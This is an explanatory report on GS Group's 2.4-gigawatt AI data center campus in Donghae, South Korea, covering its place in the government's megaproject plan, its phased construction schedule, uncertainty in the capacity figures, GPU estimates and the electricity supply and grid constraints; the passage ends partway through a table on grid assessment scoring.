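# GS Group's AI data center campus in Donghae, South Korea

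## What is GS building in Donghae, and how does it fit the national plan?

GS Group, a South Korean conglomerate in oil refining, energy, construction and retail, is building a campus of AI data centers in Donghae, a city on the east coast in Gangwon Province. AI data centers house the specialized computers that train and run AI systems. GS plans 2.4 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity in two phases of 1.2 GW each. Construction began on 28 November 2026. The campus is part of a much larger programme, which the government announced in June, to put chip plants, data centers and robot factories in regions outside Seoul.

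GS held the groundbreaking in the Bukpyeong No. 2 General Industrial Complex, where the first buildings will stand. President Lee Jae Myung attended, as did the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, the governor of Gangwon, the mayor of Donghae and three members of the National Assembly, according to 이 (2026), *李대통령, 동해 AIDC 착공식서 전폭 지원 약속*, on the news site Pressian. One of the three represents Donghae and another chairs the committee on science and technology. The guest list in 최 (2026), *李, '亞 최대' GS 동해 AIDC 착공식 참석*, includes politicians from both main parties. GS's chairman, Huh Tae-soo, brought the heads of the group's construction company, its local power company and the new company that will develop the campus.

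Lee's speech was mostly about speed. He described AI as a war that nations are fighting without gunfire, in which "being one step late could leave a nation chasing the leaders indefinitely" (translation from No, 2026, *GS lays first stone of Asia's biggest AI data center campus*). He called the center Asia's largest AI infrastructure, a claim that depends on what one counts, and said it would draw early investment from global companies. He said Gangwon's sweat and resources had built the frame of Korean industry, and the province would now become a base for AI. In the passages that the press quoted, Lee promised all the government's capabilities but named no sum of money. He also praised the province and the city, which had finished the main permits in three months (장, 2026, *李대통령 "AI 경쟁, 총성 없는 전쟁"*).

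Huh spoke more about the region. He hoped that people, who already go to Donghae to watch the sun rise over the sea, would one day also come to see the future of the AI industry. He promised jobs, opportunities for local firms and a reason for the region's young people to imagine a future there. He also wanted the site to be "the starting point for Korea's leap into a global hub". Afterwards President Lee looked over equipment from Korean suppliers. 이 reports that when LG Electronics explained that its cooling system used no water, Lee repeated the claim as a question.

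GS set up GS AI Infrastructure, the company in charge of the campus, on 11 June 2026, less than three weeks before the government announced its programme and five and a half months before the groundbreaking. It is a subsidiary of GS Holdings, the group's parent company (Han, 2026, *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort*). Because the company is so new, it has to rely on its sister companies for experience. GS E&C, the construction arm, designs and builds. GS Caltex, the oil refiner, has liquid-cooling technology, and other affiliates generate power.

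GS chose the Bukpyeong complex for its power supply, its transport links and the chance of finding enough land, according to 장 (2026), in *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도*, a report for the news site iNews24. Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new* (2026) also reports that GS cited the region's abundant electricity generation. Reports of the plot's size differ slightly. In July, when GS signed an agreement with the province and the city, w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026) gave it as 231,000 square meters. In November, 장 reported about 80,000 pyeong, or roughly 264,000 square meters. The plot is too small for even the first half of the campus, so GS plans to put 700 megawatts (MW) there and another 500 MW on additional land.

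### Why power is the measure

An AI data center mostly does arithmetic, whereas an ordinary data center stores files and runs websites and company software. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, and the computers must do multiplications with a large share of them to produce each piece of an answer. They do this on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first designed to draw images. GPUs suit AI because they carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a model, which means adjusting its numbers to improve its answers, can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. Answering users' questions, called inference, continues for as long as the model has users.

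Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, often a short word or part of a longer one. Korean officials have started calling AI data centers "token factories". *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) reports that Bae, the science minister, put their output at up to 400 trillion tokens per gigawatt. It gives no time period for that output, such as a day or a year, so the figure is hard to use.

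Almost all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat, so a good part of any AI data center is cooling equipment. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, is building a smaller data center than GS's in the southeastern city of Gumi, with the usual cooling arrangement. *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026) describes air cooling for the storage and networking servers and liquid cooling for the densely packed GPU servers, which run too hot for air alone. Both systems have backup power supplies.

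A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large power station. Both units measure the rate of energy use, so a data center drawing a steady 1 GW uses one gigawatt-hour of energy in an hour. The industry measures a data center's size by its power because the electricity supply sets a limit that is slow and expensive to raise. Server counts and floor area become less informative as a building ages, because each generation of chips does more work than the last. The accounting firm Samil PwC, in a briefing on the government's programme, says that a secure power supply often matters more to an AI data center's competitiveness than the number of servers in it.

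There is a catch, which is that a data center has more than one power figure. The IT load is the power that the computers use. The total includes cooling and the losses in transformers and cables. Engineers express the relation as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total power ÷ IT load

With a PUE of 1.3, every 100 MW of computing needs 130 MW from the grid. As an illustration, if Donghae had that PUE and 2.4 GW were its total power, the computers would get about 1.85 GW. If 2.4 GW were the IT load, the campus would need about 3.1 GW from the grid, and the extra 700 MW or so would take a fair-sized power station to supply. Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026) lists the government's national targets, which include Donghae, under the heading "total power capacity". This is only weak evidence that 2.4 GW is the total, since the firm compiled the list from press reports.

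According to the same list, all of South Korea's existing data centers total 2.57 GW in 2026, mostly for ordinary servers and cloud computing. GS's campus alone would nearly match that.

### The three megaprojects

Lee presented the national programme on 29 June 2026 at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office, with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him. Its three "megaprojects" are semiconductors, AI data centers and "physical AI", which means AI in robots and other machines. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), the official account, gives the cost as 1,558 trillion won, about $1 trillion at that day's exchange rate.

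More than half of this is for memory chips. *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix are each to build two memory plants in the southwest, for 800 trillion won in all. A further 81 trillion won is for plants in the central Chungcheong region that will make high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on. AI data centers account for 550 trillion won. The items with a published price add up to 1,461 trillion won, according to Samil PwC, which leaves about 97 trillion won of the official total unexplained. Physical AI, which has no price in that list, may account for part of the gap.

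Very little of the 550 trillion won planned for data centers can be public money. Herald Business reported the science minister as saying that the government would invest it, while Reuters reported that the companies would. Reuters' version is much more plausible, because the government's entire annual budget is about 728 trillion won. The state mainly offers help with electricity, water, land and permits. It promised to publish which high-voltage substations have spare capacity, to speed up the grid reviews that large electricity users must pass outside the Seoul region, and to create a special electricity rate for AI data centers. w.media's *South Korea launches public-private AI data center alliance* (2026) reported that the science ministry also formed an alliance of agencies and companies in July to coordinate the building.

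The target for data centers is 18.4 GW by 2035, about seven times what the country has now. The government wants 8.4 GW of it by 2029 and another 10 GW in the six years after that. Three groups of companies make up the whole figure, as Han reported from the June briefing:

| Company | By 2029 | By 2035 | Share of the 2035 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group | 5 GW | 15 GW | 82% |
| GS Group | 2.4 GW | 2.4 GW | 13% |
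| Naver | 1 GW | 1 GW | 5% |
| Total | 8.4 GW | 18.4 GW | 100% |

SK, South Korea's second-largest conglomerate, plans to split its first 5 GW among Ulsan (1 GW), the southwest (1 GW), the center (1 GW), and Daegu and North Gyeongsang (2 GW combined). Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, will build around its existing data center in Sejong. GS is the only one of the three putting all its capacity in one city. Its 2.4 GW is about 13% of the 2035 target but 29% of the capacity due by 2029.

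It is unclear how firm the plan's other entries are. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that the first 5 GW would go where SK already had power and land, but the group's telecom company told regulators in June that it was still considering how to pay, with foreign technology companies and overseas capital among the possibilities. Han reported that Naver planned 55 MW in the first half of 2027, 200 MW by 2028, and a gigawatt only "in the long term", whereas the national target counts the full gigawatt by 2029. The 2029 date is itself ambiguous, since Samil PwC describes the 8.4 GW as entering service in stages from that year, not as fully built by then.

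### What "first phase" means

Accounts of the groundbreaking use "first phase" to mean different things. GS means the first 1.2 GW of its own campus, due in 2029. Korea Pro also uses the phrase this way, which is the clearest usage. The government means the 8.4 GW that SK, GS and Naver are to build between them, which includes both halves of the Donghae campus.

Some press reports don't clearly distinguish the campus from the national plan. No's report described the campus as the first phase of plans to make Korea an AI hub, which is true only in the sense that it comes early. The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026) said that the project has two phases of 1.2 GW each and called the Donghae facility "part of the first phase". GS has announced both phases for Donghae, but a reader could easily conclude from this wording that the second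 will be built in another city.

GS could finish phase one on schedule in 2029 and still have delivered only half of the capacity that the government's 2029 figure assumes from it. In June, GS still planned to meet that figure by completing 1.2 GW by 2028 and the full 2.4 GW by 2029. By the groundbreaking, GS had pushed the first 1.2 GW back to 2029. Unless it builds phase two almost in parallel with phase one, the national total for 2029 will be as much as 1.2 GW short.

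### First to start, at a certain size

*AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동* (박, 2026), citing the science ministry's announcement, reports that Donghae is the first gigawatt-scale data center in the programme to begin construction, though several smaller AI data centers were already under way.

Samsung SDS broke ground on a data center in Gumi on 2 November, less than four weeks before GS. The center will start at 60 MW and can expand to 120 MW, and Samsung aims to finish it by the end of 2028. It belongs to Samsung's own investment plan for the southeast and is not part of the 18.4 GW. On 3 August, a consortium that includes Samsung SDS had begun work on the National AI Computing Center in Haenam, at the country's southwestern tip (Han, 2026, *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War*). This public-private project is meant to give Korean users computing power that does not depend on foreign technology companies.

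SK's site in Ulsan, an industrial city on the southeast coast, started earliest. Lee attended the launch ceremony there on 20 June 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. The megaproject programme did not exist until a year later. SK is building the center with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center* listed its size as 100 MW, with groundbreaking due in August 2025 and operation planned for 2027. Lee returned to see the construction on 21 November 2026, a week before the ceremony in Donghae.

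The first block GS will complete in Donghae, in the second quarter of 2028, is also 100 MW, about 4% of the planned campus. GS's claim to be first therefore depends on the size of the whole plan. If both companies keep to schedule, SK will have a center of the same size running in Ulsan before GS opens its own.

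## How much capacity is planned, and by when?

The press has reported a building permit for only 100 MW of the 2.4 GW that GS plans in Donghae. GS described the ceremony on 28 November as the start of phase one, and 송 (2026), in *GS, 1.2GW AI 데이터센터 착공…허태수 “글로벌 AI 허브로*, put the full 1.2 GW in the headline. But Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026), drawing on the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that construction began on one-twelfth of phase one, a 100 MW portion that already had its building and power permits.

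### The stages

GS expects to finish the first block in the second quarter of 2028. The Seoul Economic Daily gave the first half of that year, which is compatible with GS's date but also allows for an earlier finish.

The first block is going up on the plot in the Bukpyeong complex, which GS has divided into three zones. To complete phase one, GS must then build the other 600 MW planned for that plot and the 500 MW on additional land. GS intends to open the buildings in stages, with the whole phase running in 2029. Phase two is due in 2030, but that date is less well sourced. It comes from Voltgrid News, citing the Seoul Economic Daily. 송 and 장 both reported GS's plans on the day of the groundbreaking but gave no date for phase two.

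| Stage | Capacity | Due | Land | Building permit | Grid approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 100 MW | Second quarter or first half of 2028 | Bukpyeong complex | Yes, October 2026 | Yes |
| Rest of the Bukpyeong plot | 600 MW | 2029 | Bukpyeong complex | None reported | Unclear |
| Additional land | 500 MW | 2029 | Location not announced | None reported | Unclear |
| Phase two | 1,200 MW | 2030 | Location not announced | None reported | None reported |

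It is unclear whether most of phase one has grid approval because the reports differ. *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수* (김, 2026) reported in September that GS had completed the grid impact assessment while pursuing the 1.2 GW first phase, which could mean that all 1.2 GW has passed. The Seoul Economic Daily mentioned power permits only for the 100 MW. Until the assessed capacity is published, 100 MW is the safer reading.

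### The plot and the missing land

The two published figures for the plot's area, 231,000 and about 264,000 square meters, are probably both conversions from round numbers of pyeong, a traditional unit of about 3.3 square meters that Koreans often use for land. The July figure of 231,000 square meters is almost exactly 70,000 pyeong, and the November figure was originally given as "about 80,000 pyeong". A plot of 75,000 pyeong could have been rounded to either number. GS may also have enlarged the plot by a seventh between July and November, but none of the November reports mentions an enlargement.

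Two industry directory entries, Baxtel's *GS AI Infra* and Data Center Map's *GS Donghae AI Data Center*, also give 231,000 square meters. They add little support for the smaller number because they closely follow the summer announcements. Data Center Map puts the site in Chuam-dong, a district of Donghae, and lists no other data center within 100 kilometers.

A more important change is the capacity GS plans for the plot. In July, w.media described the whole 2.4 GW campus as standing on the 231,000 square meters, which would be more than 10 MW per 1,000 square meters. The November plan puts 700 MW on about 264,000 square meters, or 2.7 MW per 1,000 square meters, roughly a quarter of the earlier density. Either the July description was imprecise and the plot was only ever meant for part of the campus, or GS found on closer study that much less would fit.

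GS has not announced where the additional land is. It could be elsewhere in the same industrial complex. In September, GS still described all of phase one as a project in Bukpyeong, according to 김's report on a company filing. 장 reports that GS also wants to build data centers outside Donghae, on land the group already owns and on new sites, but these are not part of the 2.4 GW.

If the rest of the campus is as dense as the November plan for Bukpyeong, GS would still need about 190,000 square meters of land for the 500 MW and about 450,000 for phase two. Together that is nearly two and a half times the area of the present plot. This is only a rough estimate, since taller buildings would need less land.

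### From agreement to construction

Gangwon Province, the city of Donghae and GS signed a memorandum of understanding on 6 July 2026, a week after the president presented the three megaprojects. 이 (2026) reported for the news site Newspim, in *강원도·동해시·GS '동해 AI데이터센터' 조성 업무협약 체결*, that Governor Woo Sang-ho, the mayor and a vice chairman of GS attended. Such a memorandum normally records what the parties intend without obliging anyone to build. GS got help with permits from the agreement, and Woo promised that the province would handle the administration so that companies could concentrate on investing. 배 (2026) reported in *전국 첫 기가와트급 '동해 GS AI데이터센터' 착공* that Woo's first order after taking office had been to set up a task force for AI data centers.

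By 15 September, ten weeks later, GS had finished the grid impact assessment and started on the building permit. 김 reported this the same day GS's plans for phase one appeared in the disclosure system of the Financial Supervisory Service, South Korea's financial regulator. The filing is still a statement of plans, but it deserves more weight than a speech or a press release because a listed company can face penalties for misleading investors.

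The authorities also had to change the industrial complex's management plan, which governs what kinds of business may operate there. 배 lists this change among the main procedures, along with the grid review and the building permit. GS also held a briefing for residents.

Governor Woo toured the site on 29 September with the mayor and the heads of three GS companies, and remarked that it was still empty. *우상호, 강원 ‘120조 메가프로젝트’ 동해 AI데이터센터 현장 점검..연내 착공 확인* (함, 2026) reported that the province expected to finish the permits by October and construction to start within the year. The city granted the building permit for the 100 MW facility in October, according to Voltgrid News, and GS broke ground on 28 November.

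President Lee praised the completion of permits in three months, which fits this record if one counts from the July agreement to October. 배's figure of five months covers the whole period up to the groundbreaking. Both are quick, but officials were handling a building permit for one block on an empty industrial plot. That speed may be harder to match for 500 MW on land that GS has not yet identified.

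The rules will also have changed by the time some of the later buildings need approval. A special law to promote AI data centers takes effect in March 2027, and the science ministry has published draft rules to go with it. Voltgrid News, citing the technology newspaper Digital Today, reported that the ministry proposed on 20 November to exempt data centers outside the Seoul region from the grid review if they are no larger than 50 MW, which is half the size of the campus's first block.

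### A year later than planned

GS's published dates for both phases moved back between the summer and the groundbreaking.

| Date of report | Reported by | First 1.2 GW | Full 2.4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | Han | 2028 | 2029 |
| 8 July 2026 | w.media | 2028 | 2029 |
| 15 September 2026 | 김 | 2028 | Not given |
| 28 November 2026 | Voltgrid News | 2029 | 2030 |

Phase one was still scheduled for 2028 in mid-September, after GS had finished the grid review. The published date changed to 2029 in the about ten weeks before the ceremony, and GS does not appear to have explained why. 송, 배 and 장 all give 2029 without mentioning the earlier date, and none quotes anyone from GS on a delay. Both directories still list the old schedule.

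Phase one could be delayed by anything from a few weeks to a year, because Baxtel gives its original deadline as December 2028 and GS has not named a month in 2029. Some early reports could be referring to the first block alone. For example, w.media wrote that the data center should be "operational by 2028". But Han and 김 both reported that GS would complete the full 1.2 GW by 2028, which the current schedule rules out.

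A 2030 date for phase two would leave the national target for 2029 the full 1.2 GW short.

The new dates are still demanding. GS plans to build the first 100 MW in 16 to 19 months. It then has at most 18 months, from July 2028 to the end of 2029, to finish the other 1,100 MW of phase one. To do this, it must put up many buildings at once and start most of them before the first block opens. If each building takes about as long as the first, GS has to begin the last ones by the summer of 2028. By then it needs the additional land, along with building permits and grid approval for everything on it. On the same assumption, phase two has to start by the summer of 2029.

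Compared with other South Korean projects, 16 to 19 months seems fast for a building of this size. Samsung SDS has scheduled about 26 months for its 60 MW center in Gumi. KT Cloud, a subsidiary of the telecom company KT, plans to spend more than three years on a 50 MW center in Incheon, according to Baxtel, though that one has 11 floors and two basement levels. But Baxtel also lists a 40 MW center in Pohang, on the coast south of Donghae, where construction had begun by October 2026 and the builders aim to finish in late 2027. GS's schedule for the first block is therefore ambitious but not implausible.

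SK's center in Ulsan is the closest match in size. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group, AWS join hands to build $5.13 billion AI data center* (2025) reported that it would have a capacity of 103 MW and be operating by 2029. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog gave the date as 2027, which may be when the first part opens. If SK does not reach the full 103 MW until 2029, GS could finish its first 100 MW sooner, even though SK started more than a year earlier.

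### What the gigawatts count

GS has not defined what its capacity figures of 100 MW, 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW measure. According to Voltgrid News, GS AI Infrastructure calls them "plan-scale values" in a listing, but does not define them as grid intake (the power drawn from the grid), IT load, or the capacity of the uninterruptible power supply, which keeps servers running for the first minutes after the grid fails. Voltgrid News concludes that nobody should read the figures as computing capacity.

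If the 1.2 GW of phase one is total power, the amount left for the computers depends on the PUE:

1,200 MW ÷ 1.2 = 1,000 MW of IT load

1,200 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 860 MW of IT load

The gap between a very efficient campus and a less efficient one is about 140 MW, more than the capacity of the first block. If the 1.2 GW is instead the IT load, the campus will need 1,440 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.2, and 1,680 MW at 1.4. GS has published neither a PUE nor a cooling design for Donghae. 배 reports only that GS may look into seawater cooling in the future.

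The capacity figure seems more likely to mean total power, at least for the first block. In a grid review, officials assess how much power a customer will draw from the network, so that is presumably the amount they approved. This is an inference from the purpose of the review, and GS could be using the larger figures differently.

The capacity figures are also more approximate than they look in English. 장 describes a 100 MW-*geup* and a 700 MW-*geup* data center, using a Korean suffix that means "class". A data center in the 100 MW class might be designed for 96 MW or 104 MW.

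All these figures are upper limits, whichever definition applies. At a constant 2.4 GW, the Donghae campus would use about 21 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is about 2% of the 945 TWh that all the world's data centers will use in 2030, according to an International Energy Agency forecast cited by 송. Actual use would be lower, because operators keep some capacity in reserve and the computers are not always busy.

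### How many GPUs?

GS has not announced how many GPUs the campus will hold, but SK's plan for Ulsan offers a basis for an estimate. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that SK plans 60,000 GPUs and 103 MW there, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. That is more than a GPU draws by itself because it includes a share of the power for other processors, the network, storage and perhaps cooling. At the same rate, the first block in Donghae would hold about 58,000 GPUs, phase one about 700,000 and the full campus 1.4 million. For comparison, Baxtel reports that Hyundai Motor Group plans 50,000 GPUs for its AI data center at Saemangeum, on the west coast.

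The estimate of 700,000 GPUs is uncertain because SK's 103 MW, like GS's figure, could be either total power or IT load. Assuming a PUE of 1.3 at both sites, phase one has room for only about 540,000 GPUs if SK's number is IT load and GS's is total power, and about 910,000 if the reverse is true.

The budgets point toward the lower end. GS puts the cost of the whole campus at up to 120 trillion won, including GPUs and memory. Korea JoongAng Daily reported a cost of 7 trillion won for SK's Ulsan data center. If the Ulsan figure also includes chips, and GS pays as much per GPU as SK, 120 trillion won would cover about a million GPUs, or about 500,000 per phase.

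Newer chips will probably reduce the number of GPUs further. SK announced its plan in June 2025, and GS will be fitting out its first block about three years later, when the leading chips will be at least a generation newer. Recent generations have used more power per chip. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, and the B200 that followed it draws about 1,000. If each GPU in Donghae needed 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment, phase one would hold 480,000. Manufacturers have also begun joining two or more pieces of silicon in one package, so the total depends partly on what counts as a GPU. Newer chips also do more calculations per watt, so phase one could have 200,000 fewer GPUs than the Ulsan ratio suggests and still do far more computing than 700,000 of the chips available in 2025.

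## Where will the electricity come from?

GS has not named an electricity supplier for the campus or published any supply contract. Voltgrid News compared several reports of the groundbreaking and found no mention of a power source, an arrangement with a utility, or the grid upgrades that would bring 100 MW to the site in 2028 and 1.2 GW in 2029. The first block has its power permit, but that does not require anyone to generate the power or build the lines.

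The campus will most likely buy its electricity from Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), at least for its first block. KEPCO is the state-controlled utility that runs the grid and sells nearly all retail electricity. GS could also try to buy directly from the Bukpyeong coal plant in Donghae, which its affiliate GS Donghae Electric Power runs. That would depend on an exception in the electricity law whose scope is unclear.

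### Plenty of power, too few lines

South Korea's large power stations are on the coast because they need seawater for cooling and, if they burn coal, a port. But about half the population lives in or around Seoul. 서 (2026) reports in *발전소 지어도 ‘송전망 정체’⋯메가프로젝트 전력 공급 시험대* that the Seoul region generates only 64.8% of the electricity it uses. Won (2026) projects in *Regional dynamics drive South Korea’s power market shift*, an analysis for S&P Global, that the region's shortfall will reach 50% by 2050.

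Much of South Korea's surplus electricity is on the east coast. Uljin, south of Donghae, has one of the world's largest nuclear power stations, and there are big coal plants in Gangneung, Samcheok and Donghae. The usual estimate in 2024 was that the region's large plants could generate about 17 GW, but the transmission lines out of the region could carry only about 11 GW. The region has too few people and factories to use all of the remaining 6 GW or so, which was more than twice the planned size of GS's campus.

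When the transmission lines are full, some plants have to cut their output. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, so the cuts fall mainly on coal. In July, w.media reported that GS's existing power infrastructure near the site was running at 30% of capacity because of delays in expanding the transmission network. That infrastructure is almost certainly the Bukpyeong plant. It has two units and a capacity of at least 1,190 MW, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Bukpyung power station*.

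KEPCO has treated the region's grid as full since May 2024, when it designated 25 east-coast substations as saturated, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *계통 포화 지역의 계통관리변전소 지정·시행에 따른 영향* (2024). Power plants connected to these substations can expect regular cuts to their output, and new plants may connect only after KEPCO finishes additional lines nearby. KEPCO gave July 2026 as the earliest date for the east coast. That month, w.media reported that GS's capacity was still mostly idle.

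The main remedy is a high-voltage direct-current line from the east coast to the Seoul region, planned for up to 8 GW in two stages. Direct current loses less energy than alternating current over long distances, but each end of the line needs a converter station to connect it to the ordinary grid. One station is planned next to the Dong-Seoul substation in Hanam, on Seoul's eastern edge, where residents and the city have resisted it. 서 reported in November that trouble with the Dong-Seoul expansion could cost 300 billion won a year. At that point, KEPCO had 283 transmission and substation projects running late and had been completing only 18.3% of its projects on time.

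The lines around Seoul are also congested for more than 60% of the year, according to *수도권 '전기길' 1년 중 60% 꽉 막혔다···AI 전력수요에 '송전망 대란' 우려* (신, 2026).

Donghae is therefore a sensible place for a data center, since it is easier to build one near the power plants than to send their electricity elsewhere. In June, Han described land near power plants as the project's key strength. That advantage may shrink once the new line opens, because the coal plants can then sell more of their output to Seoul and will have less reason to offer it cheaply to a neighbor. The buildings should last for decades, but GS is planning them around a power surplus that KEPCO is trying to eliminate.

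### One coal plant and 2.4 gigawatts

A year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly consumption at constant full load is easy to work out:

Phase one: 1.2 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 TWh

Full campus: 2.4 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 21 TWh

Bukpyeong plant at full output: 1.19 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.4 TWh

Running at full capacity all year, the Bukpyeong plant would generate just under the electricity needed for phase one and half of that needed for the full campus. These figures assume that GS's capacities for the campus refer to total power, not IT load.

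In practice the plant would cover less. If it runs at 30% of capacity now, about 830 MW is idle, or 7.3 TWh a year. That is ample for the first block and enough for the 700 MW that GS plans on the Bukpyeong plot, but not for the further 500 MW of phase one. A coal plant also uses around 5% of its output to run its own pumps, fans and mills, and each unit has to stop for maintenance. If the two units are the same size, losing one removes about 595 MW at once. A data center cannot shut down half its computers for several weeks a year, so the campus would need a large grid connection as backup even with its own power station next door.

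GS could take the plant's whole output instead of using only its idle capacity. Its current customers would then need about 3 TWh a year from elsewhere, which other constrained plants on the coast could probably supply. Phase two would need another source of about the same size. The coal plants in Samcheok and Gangneung are large enough, but other companies own them.

### Supply through KEPCO

Gangwon Province has proposed supplying the campus in stages through two existing substations, Donghae and Bukpyeong. *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* (이, 2026), a Newspim article from 6 September, reports the proposal and describes supplying so much power as the project's key problem. A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the main transmission lines so that local networks and large customers can use it. Using existing substations avoids a search for land that can take years, but they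 may need new transformers and lines to carry hundreds of extra megawatts.

SK's 103 MW data center in Ulsan is almost the same size as GS's first block, so it gives some idea of what the first stage requires. *Korea's 50 MW grid pass for AI data centres* (Sean, 2026), on the news site Second Order, reports that the first Ulsan building was due to receive power at 154 kilovolts in December 2026, ten months before SK hands it over to Amazon. If GS needs a similar interval, it will need power at Donghae by about mid-2027 to open the first block on time.

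Three days after 이's report, on 9 September, the province and KEPCO signed a memorandum of understanding to cooperate on power infrastructure for the data center and on the national backbone grid. *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026) described power supply as the biggest obstacle to attracting AI data centers to Gangwon. The two sides will set up a working group and work together on permits, consultations with other agencies and public acceptance. KEPCO said it would expand the grid ahead of need and promote the use of electricity in the region that generates it. Governor Woo promised administrative support, including help in dealing with residents.

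The memorandum, as Kim reports it, specifies no amount of power and no delivery date. GS did not sign it. Four weeks earlier, KEPCO had made a much firmer commitment to the same national programme's chip plants in Honam, the country's southwest. Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029* reports that KEPCO signed an agreement on 12 August to supply 3 GW from 2029 and plans to build two substations. The total for industrial complexes in the region will later exceed 6 GW, according to the article. No such agreement for Donghae has become public.

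KEPCO's customers pay for power from the whole grid, but their electricity comes mostly from nearby plants with spare capacity. If the campus signs an ordinary KEPCO contract while the transmission lines out of the region are still full, nearby coal plants will probably produce much of the additional power. KEPCO would be responsible for replacing the lost power if a plant broke down.

The price of this power may fall. Besides the promised special rate for AI data centers, the government is preparing lower industrial rates outside the Seoul region. *지방 전기료 낮추자 민간발전사 '불똥'···매출 6600억 하락 우려* (고, 2026) reports that the government is also considering regional wholesale prices. One wholesale price now covers most of the country. If the price outside the Seoul region fell by 10.6 won per kilowatt-hour, 17 private generators would lose about 660 billion won a year in sales, according to data from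 the Korea Power Exchange, which runs the wholesale market.

GS could gain from the reform as a buyer of electricity and lose as a seller. If phase one used 10.5 TWh a year and its bill fell by the full 10.6 won per kWh, it would save about 110 billion won a year. The Bukpyeong plant would lose nearly the same amount on its market sales at full output, or about 33 billion won at 30% output. Lower market revenue would also make it more attractive for the plant's operator to sell directly to a neighbor.

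### Buying straight from a power plant

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a contract to buy electricity from a particular generator, usually for many years. South Korea allows customers to sign PPAs directly with generators, without KEPCO as the seller, but the ordinary rules cover only solar, wind, hydro, marine, geothermal and bioenergy. GS therefore could not use them to buy directly from a coal plant or from the reactors in Uljin. The news site Bizhankook contrasts this with the United States, where technology companies have also signed PPAs for nuclear power.

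There is an exception for places like Donghae. An amendment to the Electric Utility Act, in force since 7 August 2024, created a new type of business for supplying electricity in areas with transmission constraints. According to Shin & Kim, a generator that cannot deliver electricity to the market because the lines are full may sell it directly to a nearby user, bypassing both the market and KEPCO. Korean reports call this a transmission-constrained PPA. The seller in Donghae would presumably be GS Donghae Electric Power, and the buyer would be GS AI Infrastructure or a company it sets up to own a building.

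The firm warned in September 2024 that the government had not yet settled the details, so nobody could tell how such a contract would work. Two years later, the headline of 이's report was still a question about whether a transmission-constrained PPA could be the solution for Donghae. The statute allows a contract that seems to suit this project unusually well, but it is too early to say that GS can use it. Much depends on the detailed rules, which could let a plant sell only the power it would otherwise have to curtail. The campus would then need another source whenever the transmission lines had spare capacity. The rules could also end the arrangement when KEPCO completes the new lines.

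It is also unclear who would set the price. If the rules leave it to the two companies, the price should fall between two limits. The minimum is the cost of the plant's extra fuel, emissions permits and wear, since the plant would otherwise stand idle. The maximum is KEPCO's rate minus any charges for using KEPCO's lines and for backup power. Because both companies belong to GS, the group gains little by moving profit from one to the other. But South Korea's competition law prohibits companies from giving affiliates unfairly favorable terms, so GS could not choose a price just to make the data center look best.

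Direct supply from the Bukpyeong plant is best treated as a plausible aim. Baxtel, an industry directory, states that the campus "will draw power directly" from the plant and thereby earn money from capacity that the grid now leaves idle. This accurately explains why GS would want such a deal, but Baxtel names no contract, and its entry still has the summer's completion dates, which GS has since pushed back. Voltgrid News, writing on the day of the groundbreaking, found no named source of power. Han's remark about land near power plants may have encouraged Baxtel's claim, but a site near a plant does not necessarily have a contract with it.

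Some companies have wanted broader rights. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has proposed building data centers and power plants together. In February, *From Trump–Chey Tae-won 'data center + power plant' push to Korea's special act* (Financial News, 2026) linked his idea to the planned law on AI data centers. The special act passed with support from both parties, and the government announced it on 9 June. The draft decree that fills in its details covers permits, grid reviews, building rules and special zones. In its account of the decree, *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) mentions no right to buy power directly from a fossil-fuel plant. The headline of an October article on the same site quotes a complaint that officials had blocked direct trade in liquefied natural gas, which probably means electricity from gas plants. If so, coal is unlikely to get easier treatment.

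Other countries are also moving to site data centers near power plants. On 2 December, Japan said it would designate areas near power stations and substations as priority sites, according to iNews24. In Texas, a group of energy companies announced 486 MW of gas generation and batteries for a data center because its grid connection will not be ready until 2029 at the earliest. The project is due to begin operating in late 2027. GS has an advantage because the power station in Donghae already exists.

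### The grid impact assessment

Before a large new user can sign up for power, it must pass a grid impact assessment, which tests whether the network can carry the load and whether the location makes sense. The government ran the system as a pilot from August 2024 and issued permanent rules on 16 November 2026. 이 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*, a report for the Electronic Times, sets out the scoring:

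| Part | What reviewers assess | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Spare supply capacity | 25 |
| Technical | How hard it is to create spare capacity | 20 |
| Technical | Measures to limit the effect on supply | 10 |
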